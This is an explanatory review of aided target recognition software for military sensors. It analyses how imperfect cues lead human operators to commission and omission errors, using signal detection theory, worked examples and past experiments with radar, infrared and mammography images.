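# Commission and omission errors caused by imperfect cues in aided target recognition

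## What aided target recognition is and which errors it can cause

Aided target recognition (AiTR) is software that marks or names likely targets in sensor data for a human operator, who makes the decision. The sensor is usually a video camera, a thermal imager or an imaging radar, and the targets are mostly vehicles, weapons and people. When part of the image resembles a target, the software draws a box around it on the operator's display, or indicates its direction with an arrow, a sound or a vibration. These signals are called cues. The operator looks at the cued location, judges what is there, and then reports it, fires at it or moves on.

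Fully automatic target recognition (ATR) has no such human step. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) gives the example of a missile seeker in the last phase of its flight. Engineers often use "ATR" for both aided and fully automatic systems, and the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* treats most ATR systems as aided in the broad sense.

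Armies want the cue mainly because it speeds up the search. Ratches, a former chief scientist of the US Army's night-vision directorate, judged in 2011 that people still distinguished targets from background much better than algorithms did, but could not search fast enough to engage targets effectively. In a city, the area to search approaches a full hemisphere. Neural networks have since narrowed or reversed the human advantage on many kinds of image, but people are still short of time to search.

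### Who works with it

Imagery analysts already use aided target recognition. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could watch it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's computer vision as part of various military workflows. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the agency, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that Maven moved analysts from scanning everything by hand to a supervisory role. This saves time, but perhaps nobody looks at the parts of the picture that the software hasn't boxed. The pace can also be high. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the agency's director at the time, Frank Whitworth, on an Army aim for units to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, or one every 3.6 seconds.

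For aircrew and vehicle gunners, the cue appears in the sight. Ratches reports that much of the older American work was for the Comanche helicopter's fire control. A later Army project, ATLAS, is for ground vehicles; in The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, Army psychologist John Graybeal describes an artificial intelligence system "that is also searching the scene" while the soldier searches it. BAE Systems planned to try its own target recognition software on Bradley fighting vehicles in January 2026, though it had no Army contract for the software, according to Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025).

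Soldiers on foot could receive cues from a small drone or in a headset. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes an Army prototype that flies to an area, searches it and sends back the targets it detects. The programme's lead, Mathew Wilson, said in the article that the Army had not yet fielded AiTR. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony et al., 2022) examines the headset version, in which the usual cue is an opaque coloured box around the person or vehicle. Evidence about gunners and foot soldiers therefore comes mostly from simulators and prototypes, whereas analysts have had working systems for years.

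### From the image to the mark

The traditional design has two stages. A detector searches the whole image for regions that stand out from their surroundings as a target would. A classifier then discards clutter, such as a hot patch of ground or an opening between two trees, and assigns each remaining region to a category as broad as "tracked vehicle" or as narrow as "T-72 tank". *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on synthetic aperture radar, divides the task the same way.

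Many current systems do both jobs in one neural network. For each detection, the network produces a rectangle around the object, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1 (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, 2024). The score ranks the detections from strongest to weakest, but it is not necessarily a probability. Fewer than 80 per cent of the objects with a score of 0.8 may be targets, especially in terrain unlike that of the training images. Pierson notes that American intelligence and defence organisations have limited doctrine for handling these scores.

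As the last step before display, the software draws a box wherever the score reaches a threshold and leaves the rest of the image unmarked.

An operator cannot always check a box by looking at the display, because the display may carry less information than the software received. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives an example in which the software receives 14 bits per pixel (16,384 grey levels) at 120 frames a second, while the operator watches 8-bit video (256 levels) at 30 frames a second. The software can therefore draw a box around a real target that the operator cannot see.

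### How engineers score the software by itself

To test the software without an operator, engineers run it on recorded images in which analysts have labelled the targets. A rule sets how close a detection must come to a labelled target to count as correct. For boxes, the rule usually requires that the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together, reach some value such as 0.5.

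The probability of detection, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the number of correct detections divided by the number of real targets. Software that marked every pixel would score 100 per cent, so engineers pair this measure with a false-alarm rate. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) defines one common version of that rate as the mean number of false detections per frame. Other versions use the number of false alarms per square degree of view for sensors on the ground, or per square kilometre for sensors in the air. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that one rock in a video can produce 30 false alarms a second or only a single one, depending on the counting rule.

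Some headline accuracy figures do not account for false alarms. *YOLOatr* (2025), a detector for thermal images, reaches up to 99.6 per cent accuracy at distances of up to 5,000 metres, but the paper does not compare that accuracy with the false-alarm rate, so a gunner could not work out from it how many of the detector's boxes are likely to be false.

The gunner needs to know the predictive value of a cue, which is the probability that a cued object is a real target. Machine-learning papers call this precision when they measure it on a test set. Predictive value depends on target prevalence, the share of images, places or trials that contain a target. Suppose the software marks 90 per cent of targets and 5 per cent of the harmless objects that resemble them. Among 100 targets and 100 such objects, it makes 95 marks, of which 90 are right. Among 10 targets and 1,000 such objects, the same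 software makes 59 marks, of which only 9 are right.

"Cue reliability" loosely means how often the software is right, but experiments measure it in different ways. It may be the share of real targets that were cued, the share of cues that were correct, or the share of all trials on which the software gave the right answer. Two studies that both report 80 per cent reliability may therefore have used aids that perform differently.

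### What the threshold does

In an invented example of the trade-off between missed targets and false alarms, a drone image contains four missile launchers, a long truck and a shed. The software scores the three launchers in the open at 0.93, 0.88 and 0.64, and the fourth, which is under netting, at 0.41. It scores the truck at 0.71 and the shed at 0.52.

| Threshold | Objects marked | Launchers marked | False cues | Uncued launchers |
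|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 (the truck) | 1 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 (truck and shed) | 0 |

A false cue marks something that is not a target or points in a direction where there is none. An uncued target is a real target that the software did not mark. Lowering the detection threshold leaves fewer targets uncued but produces more false cues, and raising it does the reverse. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the probability of detection against false alarms for every threshold. A better algorithm raises this curve, whereas changing the threshold only moves the system along it.

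Cueing is false-alarm-prone when most of its errors are false cues, and miss-prone when most are uncued targets. Developers can choose between these, within limits, when they set the threshold. According to Ratches, they usually start from the number of false alarms the mission can tolerate. He writes that the operator will turn the system off if there are too many. Shooting at a false target also gives away the shooter's position, while a miss can leave a launcher unreported. Developers can't control the balance of errors exactly, because a threshold may give a different balance in new terrain than it did on the test images.

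### Commission and omission

With the threshold at 0.60, the operator sees four boxes, three around launchers and one around the truck. The fourth launcher, under its netting, has no box.

An operator makes a commission error by reporting the truck as a launcher because the software drew a box around it, and an omission error by overlooking the launcher under the netting because it has no box. The software is also wrong in both cases, but its mistakes are separate from the operator's because the operator can still reject the truck and find the netted launcher.

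It is hard to show that cues caused an error, because people also make errors without them. An operator without software may mistake a long truck for a launcher or miss a launcher hidden by netting. To determine how many errors the cues caused, researchers must compare aided performance with the unaided baseline, which is the performance of the same kind of operator on the same material without cues.

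The distinction between omission and commission errors comes from research on cockpit automation in the 1990s by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a project for NASA, defines omission errors as failures to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. Commission errors happen when people follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. The group called the underlying tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combined this work with research on complacency, the failure to monitor automation closely enough when other tasks compete for attention. It found that complacency affected experts as well as novices and that simple practice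 did not eliminate it.

Researchers using signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a faint signal from noise, may call every false alarm an error of commission and every miss an error of omission, whether or not any aid was present. In the chapters that follow, "commission error" has only the narrower meaning from automation research, which is accepting a false target because of a cue.

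The theory also supplies two measures that many of the experiments report. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well an observer tells targets from non-targets. The criterion, c, is how readily the observer says "target". If H is the share of targets that the observer calls targets, F is the share of non-targets that the observer calls targets, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, then

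d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

An observer with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. An observer with 93 per cent hits and 31 per cent false alarms also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about −0.5. The second observer is no better at telling targets from non-targets, but says "target" more readily. A box can make an operator more willing to call the object inside it a target, and the lack of a box can make the operator less willing to do so elsewhere. An operator who knows that three of the four boxes in the drone image are right has good reason to require less evidence inside a box than outside, but this shift does harm when it goes further than the quality of the cues warrants.

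### Following the cue and trusting the silence

Operators respond to cues in two ways that can change independently. Compliance is acting on a cue when one appears. Reliance is taking the absence of a cue to mean that there is no target. Excessive compliance leads to commission errors, and excessive reliance leads to omission errors. A crew that has seen the system wrongly mark several sheds in a row as targets might become slower to act on the next cue while still assuming that unmarked ground contains no targets.

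Operators can also make omission errors without assuming that the unmarked parts of the display are free of targets. In attentional tunnelling, they focus on the cued location at the expense of the rest of the scene. The operator with the drone image may know that the software misses launchers under netting and still spend the available seconds on the four boxes.

Operators who have both the image and the cues can miss things they would have caught without the cues. In principle they should at least match the better of the two, since they could do as well as an unaided person by ignoring every cue, or as well as the software by accepting every cue. One of Skitka's experiments shows how the combination can go wrong. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced instrument events but failed to announce 6 in 100. Over all 100 events the students with the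 aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the students without the aid missed 0.18. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the instruments could not. They also estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events, well below the true 94, so too high an opinion of the aid cannot explain their extra misses.

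Anyone who looked at those instruments could read them easily. In target recognition, however, the netting that lowers the software's score for a launcher also hides the launcher from the operator, so the cue is most likely to be missing where the operator most needs it.

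## Calculating how an imperfect cue changes a crew's errors

How much harm a missing box does depends on how often the software leaves one out and on what the operator does when that happens. The same is true of false boxes. Two short sums put these quantities together. Let h be the cuer's own hit rate, the share of real targets that the software marks, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets that it marks. Every target is either cued or uncued, so

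team hit rate = h × P(accept | cued target) + (1 − h) × P(find | uncued target),

where P(accept | cued target) is the probability that the operator accepts a target, given that it has a cue. Non-targets divide in the same way:

team false-alarm rate = f × P(accept | false cue) + (1 − f) × P(false alarm | uncued non-target).

Both lines are identities, so they hold for every crew and every cuer, however the crew makes decisions, as long as the analyst can count the non-targets. Counting them is easy with a set of vehicles or separate images. In open terrain, the analyst first has to choose a unit to count, such as a square kilometre.

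The four probabilities describe the operator. Compliance with the cues raises the first probability in each line, and reliance on their absence lowers the second.

The psychologists Robinson and Sorkin built these sums into their 1985 contingent criterion model, in which the operator requires less evidence after a cue than without one. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) took the first line from reliability engineering and wrote it in terms of the failures of two components, a radiologist and software that marks suspicious places on a mammogram.

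A single figure for cue reliability can't replace h and f. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a collision alert that was right on 60 of 80 events in each of two experiments. In the first experiment, the alert detected 78 per cent of the conflicts and gave a false alert on 29 per cent of the harmless events. In the second, which used a lower threshold, the figures were 91 and 47 per cent.

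### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst without software finds 80 per cent of targets and wrongly reports 5 per cent of non-targets. The analyst is given a cuer with h = 0.6 and f = 0.2. With the cuer's boxes on the display, the analyst accepts 95 per cent of cued targets, finds 40 per cent of uncued ones, accepts 40 per cent of false cues and wrongly reports 3 per cent of uncued non-targets.

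team hit rate = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73

team false-alarm rate = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.104

The aided analyst makes more omission errors and more commission errors than the unaided analyst. The table shows this result for 1,000 targets and 1,000 non-targets. It also includes a better cuer that marks 90 per cent of targets, with everything else unchanged.

| | Unaided | Cuer with h = 0.6 | Cuer with h = 0.9 |
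|---|---|---|---|
| Cued targets accepted | – | 570 of 600 | 855 of 900 |
| Uncued targets found | – | 160 of 400 | 40 of 100 |
| **All targets found** | **800** | **730** | **895** |
| False cues accepted | – | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Uncued non-targets reported | – | 24 of 800 | 24 of 800 |
| **All false alarms** | **50** | **104** | **104** |
| d′ | 2.49 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

The weaker cuer does help the analyst find some targets. If the analyst working alone would have found 80 per cent of any group of targets, that would have been 480 of the 600 cued targets, and the boxes added 90 more. Among the 400 uncued targets, however, the analyst found only 160 with the cuer, compared with 320 without it.

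With the better cuer, the analyst still overlooks six in ten uncued targets and raises twice as many false alarms as without the software. These errors would not show in a trial that reported only the hit rate, which rises from 80 to about 90 per cent. Skitka's flying experiment had the same pattern, with a better total but extra misses.

The break-even hit rate is h = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73 per cent. This figure would change if any of the invented percentages changed, and it is a different quantity from the overall reliability of about 70 per cent that reviewers have estimated from experiments. With ten times as many non-targets, the 54 extra false alarms would become 540.

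Averages over all targets can also mislead a developer. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers. In their example, nine in ten cancers are easy, and the software misses 7 per cent of these. Those misses hardly matter, because readers fail on 18 per cent of the easy cancers that the software misses and 14 per cent of those it marks. The software misses 41 per cent of the difficult cancers, and readers fail on 90 per cent of those it misses, compared with 40 per cent of those it marks. Overall, readers miss 18.9 per cent of cancers.

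Suppose the developer can cut the software's misses to a tenth on either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. Choosing the easy cancers removes more software misses, 5.7 per 100 cancers against 3.7, but lowers the readers' overall miss rate less, to 18.7 per cent rather than 17.1. The equivalent of choosing the difficult cancers in target recognition would be to improve the software on launchers under netting, even though most launchers in the test images stand in the open.

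### What the best combination could achieve

Hits and false alarms can move in opposite directions, so it helps to convert them into sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). Sensitivity is about 2.5 (0.84 + 1.64) for the unaided analyst and about 1.9 (0.61 + 1.26) for the analyst with the weaker cuer. With the cuer, the analyst is much readier to say "target" inside the boxes, where c falls to −0.70, and much less ready outside them, where it rises to 1.07. These shifts largely offset each other, so the overall criterion hardly changes, from 0.40 to 0.32.

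Other aids shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people compared pairs of faces using software that gave either a similarity score or a plain verdict. The plain verdict made them more willing to answer "match", and they accepted more mismatched pairs, an increase that d′ alone would not have shown because it was comparable under both.

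To judge an aided d′ of 1.9, one needs to know what the analyst and the cuer could have achieved together. Suppose that each of them turns an object into a number that is higher the more the object looks like a target. Both numbers vary with a standard deviation of 1, and on average they are higher for targets than for non-targets by d′₁ and d′₂. The best rule adds the two numbers after multiplying each by its own d′. In the weighted sum, targets and non-targets then lie d′₁² + d′₂² apart on average, and the standard deviation is √(d′₁² + d′₂²). Dividing one by the other gives

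ideal d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

The hypothetical cuer, with a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, has a d′ of about 1.1. The analyst's d′ is 2.5, and combining the two ideally would raise it to about 2.7, a gain of only 0.2 over the analyst alone.

This formula assumes that the analyst and the software make independent errors, so an object that misleads the analyst is no more likely than any other to mislead the software. But netting and shadow affect both. If the analyst's and the software's numbers have a correlation of 0.3, both among targets and among non-targets, the best possible d′ in the example falls from 2.7 to about 2.5, and almost all of the benefit disappears.

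A yes/no cue cannot reach the ideal even with independent errors, because the threshold discards information. The software might score one object at 0.93 and another at 0.61, but with a threshold of 0.60 the display marks both with identical boxes, so the operator cannot give the stronger detection more weight. The operator can then do no better than use two criteria, a lenient one inside boxes and a strict one elsewhere.

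Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much this policy can achieve. For many pairs of human and aid they tried one alert threshold after another, worked out the operator's two best criteria each time, and kept the highest team d′. When human and aid both have a d′ of 1, the team can reach about 1.3, where the ideal formula gives 1.41. An aid with a d′ of 0.5 raises the same person only to 1.08. If the aid has a d′ of 2, the person adds almost nothing to it, and the team reaches 2.06. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. Their results fit a simple approximation,

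best d′ with a yes/no cue ≈ √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 d′₁d′₂),

which gives about 2.56 for the invented analyst and cuer. The exact formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a later experiment, give 2.63 if half the objects are targets. In more familiar terms, an analyst with this eyesight and no leaning either way would have 89.3 per cent hits and 10.7 per cent false alarms alone, and 90.5 and 9.3 per cent with the best possible use of the boxes. There is very little to gain from this cuer and, as the worked example shows, a good deal to lose.

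Meyer and Kuchar also varied how far apart the operator sets the two criteria. An operator who sets them equal ignores the aid and performs as if alone, while one who sets them very far apart always follows the aid and performs only as well as it does. When the aid is much weaker than the operator, only a narrow range of settings helps, and setting the criteria further apart than that makes the team perform worse than the operator would alone.

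The invented analyst has overshot by setting the two criteria about 1.8 apart, when the best separation for this cuer is about 0.7. But overshooting accounts for only a small part of the fall in team d′. An analyst who used the same two criteria and kept a d′ of 2.5 on every object would still have a team d′ of about 2.4. The rest of the fall, to 1.9, comes from poorer discrimination, since the four percentages imply a d′ of 1.9 inside the boxes and 1.6 outside. An analyst who glances at boxed objects and hurries over the rest of the picture could produce such numbers. The distinction between trusting the silence and attentional tunnelling matters in practice because better advice about the cuer's reliability might correct the criteria, but it would not give the analyst more time to look.

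### How far real observers fall short

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with these ideals in three experiments. The 113 participants looked at squares of random blue and orange dots and decided which colour filled more of the square. The majority colour filled about 52 per cent. After practising with and without an aid, each person judged 100 squares alone and 100 with the aid, which was right 93 per cent of the time and had a d′ of 3. Alone, the participants had about 82 per cent hits and 14 per cent false alarms, a d′ of about 2.

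Over the three experiments, the aid raised d′ by 0.54. Bartlett and McCarley then used each person's unaided score to calculate the d′ that each of seven fixed strategies would have produced. The last column shows how far each prediction was above or below the d′ people achieved with the aid.

| Strategy | What the operator does | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Combines both sets of evidence, giving the better source more weight | +1.00 |
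| Uniform weighting | Combines both sets of evidence with equal weight | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shifts the criterion by the right amount after each yes or no | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no" only if person and aid both would | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever of the two is better | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | In a disagreement, sides with the aid 93 per cent of the time | +0.11 |
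| Coin flip | In a disagreement, sides with the aid half the time | −0.27 |

People's sensitivity fell one unit of d′ short of the ideal, and most would have scored higher by always copying the aid's answer. Probability matching came closest to their sensitivity, but they were probably not using it, since it predicts much larger criterion shifts than they made. They shifted their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as was optimal, averaging −0.54 after a yes from the aid and 0.60 after a no, when the best settings were −1.19 and 1.19.

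Two of the more flexible models that Bartlett and McCarley fitted did about equally well. In the first, people shift their criterion too little. In the second, people who disagree with the aid defer to it at a fixed rate that differs from person to person. The second model fitted best when those rates were spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first because they found it implausible that people would have no common tendency, but their data do not show which model is right. A gunner who shifts a criterion will still overrule a false cue when the evidence against it is plain, while one who defers at a fixed rate is as likely to accept an obvious false cue as a subtle one.

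In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, so participants could have beaten the limit for yes/no cues, but they did no better than those who saw only the verdict. Points for correct answers made no clear difference either. Bartlett and McCarley tried other formats for the aid's judgments in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, and people depended on the aid as before.

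The task with patches of coloured dots required no searching. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, moved closer to target recognition by asking people to find a knife in colour X-ray images of luggage. The aid was again 93 per cent reliable, and it gave its verdict in words. Across three experiments, they varied when the verdict appeared, how certain people could be about the target's appearance, and how common knives were. These changes made little difference, and performance was now closest to the coin flip, the worst of the strategies. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also places aided face matching nearest the least efficient strategies.

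These people underused a good aid and the invented analyst overused a poor one, but both errors can come from the same habit. Meyer and Kuchar reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people adjust too little to an aid's quality, so they give too little weight to valid aids and too much to worthless ones. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people worked with aids of different reliability on tasks of different difficulty. They fell furthest short of the optimum with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task, where they should have relied on the aid most.

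The kind of error a crew tends to make depends on whether the gunner or the software is better at recognizing targets. When the software is better, the gunner's typical error is to reject a correct cue. Commission and omission errors are the larger concern when the software is worse, for instance in terrain unlike its training images.

The benchmarks are less informative about attention because the aids in the dot and luggage experiments judged the whole image without giving a location, so they could not draw anyone's eyes to one spot and away from another. A cue that gives a location can do more good as well as more harm. In a 1977 experiment by Murrell, described by Meyer and Kuchar, people looked for a longer line among 16 lines in four groups, and a cue helped them only when it indicated the group.

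### Whether the cue caused the error

In the worked example, the analyst accepts 95 per cent of cued targets and finds 40 per cent of uncued ones. Some of this 55-point gap would exist even without the cues, because software tends to mark the targets that are easy to see. Strigini and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own figures, where readers may fail more often on the cancers that the software missed simply because those cancers are harder for everyone to detect.

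To separate a cue's effect from differences between the objects themselves, an experimenter has to show the same object with and without its cue. The trade magazine Patient Care reported a reader study that made this comparison. Doctors who used the software found 83.1 per cent of the cancers it had marked and 30.1 per cent of those it had not, a gap of 53 points. Without the software, doctors found 82.7 per cent of the first group and 37.4 per cent of the second, so about 45 points of the gap existed without the marks. The missing marks lowered detection of the second group by about 7 points, or about one in five of the unmarked cancers that doctors would otherwise have found.

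Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found a larger effect in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, so that the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancer cases. The software had placed no mark on nine of those 20 and had marked only the wrong places on the other eleven. Twenty film readers judged the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others judged them without the marks.

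| Cancers | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked | 21% | 46% |

Some of the cancers may have been invisible on the films. When Alberdi and colleagues removed six that experienced readers considered undetectable, the figures for unmarked cancers became 33 and 54 per cent, so the difference remained.

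The researchers added the group that read without the software only after the group that used it had done surprisingly badly, so readers were not randomly assigned. The group with the software also did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers, although that difference could be due to chance. If those 9 points reflect more cautious readers in that group, about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers could be attributed to the missing marks.

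*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) applied the same test to military cues. Twelve observers looked for a missile launcher in 180 radar images, once with four cue boxes on each image and once without. On average, the boxes changed neither accuracy nor d′. But on the images where all four boxes were false, the observers did worse than on the same images without boxes.

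An experimenter can also decide at random which targets receive a cue. Cueing is then unrelated to difficulty, so the experiment gives a clean estimate of how a missing cue changes errors on an average target. The estimate may not carry over to the targets that real software misses. An operator may notice a launcher in the open without a box, but one under netting may require a careful search, which the boxes elsewhere have cut short.

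### Why small trials miss the effect

A better cuer leaves fewer uncued targets in a trial. If a cuer marks 90 per cent of 40 targets, four remain uncued. If the operator finds two of those, the estimated detection rate for uncued targets is 50 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 93 per cent. That result is compatible with an operator who has almost stopped looking outside the cued areas and with one who finds nearly everything there. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would require roughly 100 uncued targets, or 1,000 targets in all at the same cueing rate.

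Adding operators only partly solves the problem. If twenty people each judge the same four uncued targets, they make 80 judgements, but the estimate still depends on four objects, and one poorly hidden launcher among them can shift it by many percentage points.

In the British trial that preceded the work of Alberdi and colleagues, fifty readers judged 180 cases with and without the software, which had no significant effect on average. Even in a trial of this size, the software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few for the analysis that Alberdi and colleagues wanted. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* and found that the software had helped the weaker readers and hindered the better ones, two effects that largely cancelled out in the average.

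Filling a trial with cases that the software missed, as Alberdi and colleagues did, yields more data on omission errors but may change the behaviour under study, because operators who notice that the cuer keeps failing will start to search for themselves. Alberdi and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the new set look like part of the earlier trial and telling nobody that the software would do worse. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought that it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. The experiment therefore measured how people who have learned to trust a cuer respond to a run of cases on which it performs much worse. That may describe a crew that takes a familiar system into new terrain, but not an analyst who has used it there for a year.

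Engineers can measure h and f on recorded images before anyone has used the cuer, but the operator's four probabilities, such as how often an operator accepts a false cue or finds an uncued target, can only be measured by observing people using it. These probabilities also do not stay fixed when the software improves. The right-hand column of the worked example was calculated on the assumption that the analyst would still find 40 per cent of uncued targets when the cuer marked 90 per cent of targets instead of 60. But an analyst who comes across uncued targets less often might search less, and the 40 per cent could fall to 20.

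## Experiments with radar, infrared and photographic images

Still images are the easiest way to study how people use cues, because the experimenter knows where every target is and can show the same picture with and without cue boxes. The US military funded a series of such experiments between 1980 and the late 1990s, and a few groups have run others since.

See and colleagues used real radar images and a real detector's mistakes. Their observers looked for a missile launcher with and without four boxes on each image. In 1995 an F-15 with an improved radar made repeated passes over three sites at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where a Soviet Scud launcher stood near a German truck of similar layout and a communications van. One site was open ground, one was a road beside a line of trees, and one was scrub with scattered pines, where the vegetation cluttered the image most. A detection program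 picked out spots that were brighter than their surroundings, and the experimenters drew boxes around the four strongest.

The launcher was in every image. On a third of the images, none of the four boxes fell on a vehicle. On another third, boxes marked the launcher and the truck, and on the rest they marked all three vehicles. The twelve observers clicked where they thought the launcher was and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. None had worked with radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier studies with similar images.

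### Images on which every cue was false

| Boxes on the image | Open ground | Treeline | Scrub | All sites | Seconds per correct answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaided) | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Four false | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Launcher and truck marked | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| All three vehicles marked | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
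| All aided images | 94% | 83% | 62% | 79% | 5.5 | 4.4 |

The observers found the launcher 79 per cent of the time both with and without boxes. When all four boxes were false, they found it 71 per cent of the time, and See and colleagues concluded that such cueing was worse than no cueing.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the fall of 8 points does not compare scores on the same set of images. The unaided 79 per cent is an average over all the images. The observers also saw the images of the all-false group without boxes, but See and colleagues did not report those scores separately. The images in that group may have been harder to begin with. The program left the launcher out of its top four when other things in the scene gave a stronger signal. Those scenes would probably have given the observers trouble too, because the experimenters had told them to look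 for three bright returns close together.

Launchers vary in how hard they are to find on radar. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (1998), See, Schneider and Kuperman showed ten people simulated images without any cues. The participants' sensitivity fell in heavy clutter, and also when the launcher pointed straight towards or away from the radar. The F-15's passes had covered every angle from tail-on to head-on.

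The results by site also fit the idea that the groups differed in difficulty. On open ground, all twelve observers found the launcher on every trial with four false boxes. They did worse without boxes and much worse with all three vehicles marked. At each site, the average over all aided images was within three points of the unaided average, as one would expect if the boxes had no effect on accuracy. Correct boxes could instead have made up for harm done by false ones, but the two effects would have had to cancel out at all three sites. See and colleagues also drew their 180 trials from only 87 images and mirrored copies of eleven of them, so some scenes must have appeared more than once, and a few unusual ones could have shaped the result for a whole group.

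The effect on confidence is easier to trust, because the overall comparison covers the same images with and without boxes. In the scrub, average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63 to 62 per cent. See and colleagues counted this as a benefit because they preferred confident operators to equally accurate ones who doubt themselves. But an analyst who is wrong nearly four times in ten has good reason for doubt, and readers of the analyst's report may take the analyst's confidence as evidence that it is correct.

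See and colleagues attributed the lack of an overall benefit to the quality of the cues. The launcher had a box on only 67 per cent of the images, and each image had three or four boxes on other things. Observers did better with three vehicles marked than with two, even though the launcher had a box in both cases. The researchers suggested that people trust a program more when the objects it marks by mistake are at least vehicles. A simpler explanation may be that the vehicles generally stood within 150 feet of one another, so three boxes close together show where the group is. The researchers did not consider whether the groups of images differed in difficulty.

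### Why earlier studies found a benefit

See and colleagues had expected the boxes to help, because most of the earlier studies they reviewed had found that cues did. Several of these studies varied the number of false cues. In 1980 Fulkerson had people search radar images for missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions. The real target always had a cue, and there were also one, four or eight false cues. People were faster and more accurate with cues than without them only when there was one false cue, though their results with one and four false cues did not differ significantly. Afterwards they said that more than four false cues distracted them and that too few made them uneasy.

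Jauer and colleagues (1986) found a similar limit with a simulated airborne radar. Operators designated the right target with a probability of 0.67 both without cues and with a cueing program that produced three false alarms per image. The probability rose to 0.90 with one false alarm per image and 0.93 with none.

Fulkerson's cues always included the target, so an observer could choose among two, five or nine boxes instead of searching the whole image. The experiment could therefore show how false cues reduce the benefit of a cuer that finds every target, but it could not show omission errors.

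Other researchers asked observers to identify ships in infrared images while a program suggested one of seven classes. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) set the program to be right 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time, and people identified more ships with it than without it at every setting. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the test with a limit of two to eight seconds per image. Accuracy was again higher with the program, although not significantly so at 50 per cent, and the time limit made no difference. The best program saved only about 0.3 seconds. Adams (1991) compared programs that were right 60 and 90 per cent of the time on images with different amounts of distortion. Both helped, and the gain was largest when observers used the more accurate program on the most distorted images.

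A program that is right half the time can still add information when the image is bad, because a guess among seven classes would be right only one time in seven. The ship was already in the picture with the suggestion attached, so people could accept a wrong suggestion but could not overlook an uncued ship.

Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) tested something closer to real cueing. Participants looked at noisy scenes with seven to ten black silhouettes, about half of them targets, and a program drew squares around some of them. It marked 90 per cent of the targets and either 10 or 40 per cent of the other objects. Participants always did better with the squares than without them. However, even the less accurate version had a d′ of about 1.5 and left only one target in ten uncued, or about one for every two scenes. Extra misses among so few uncued targets would have made little difference to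 the total.

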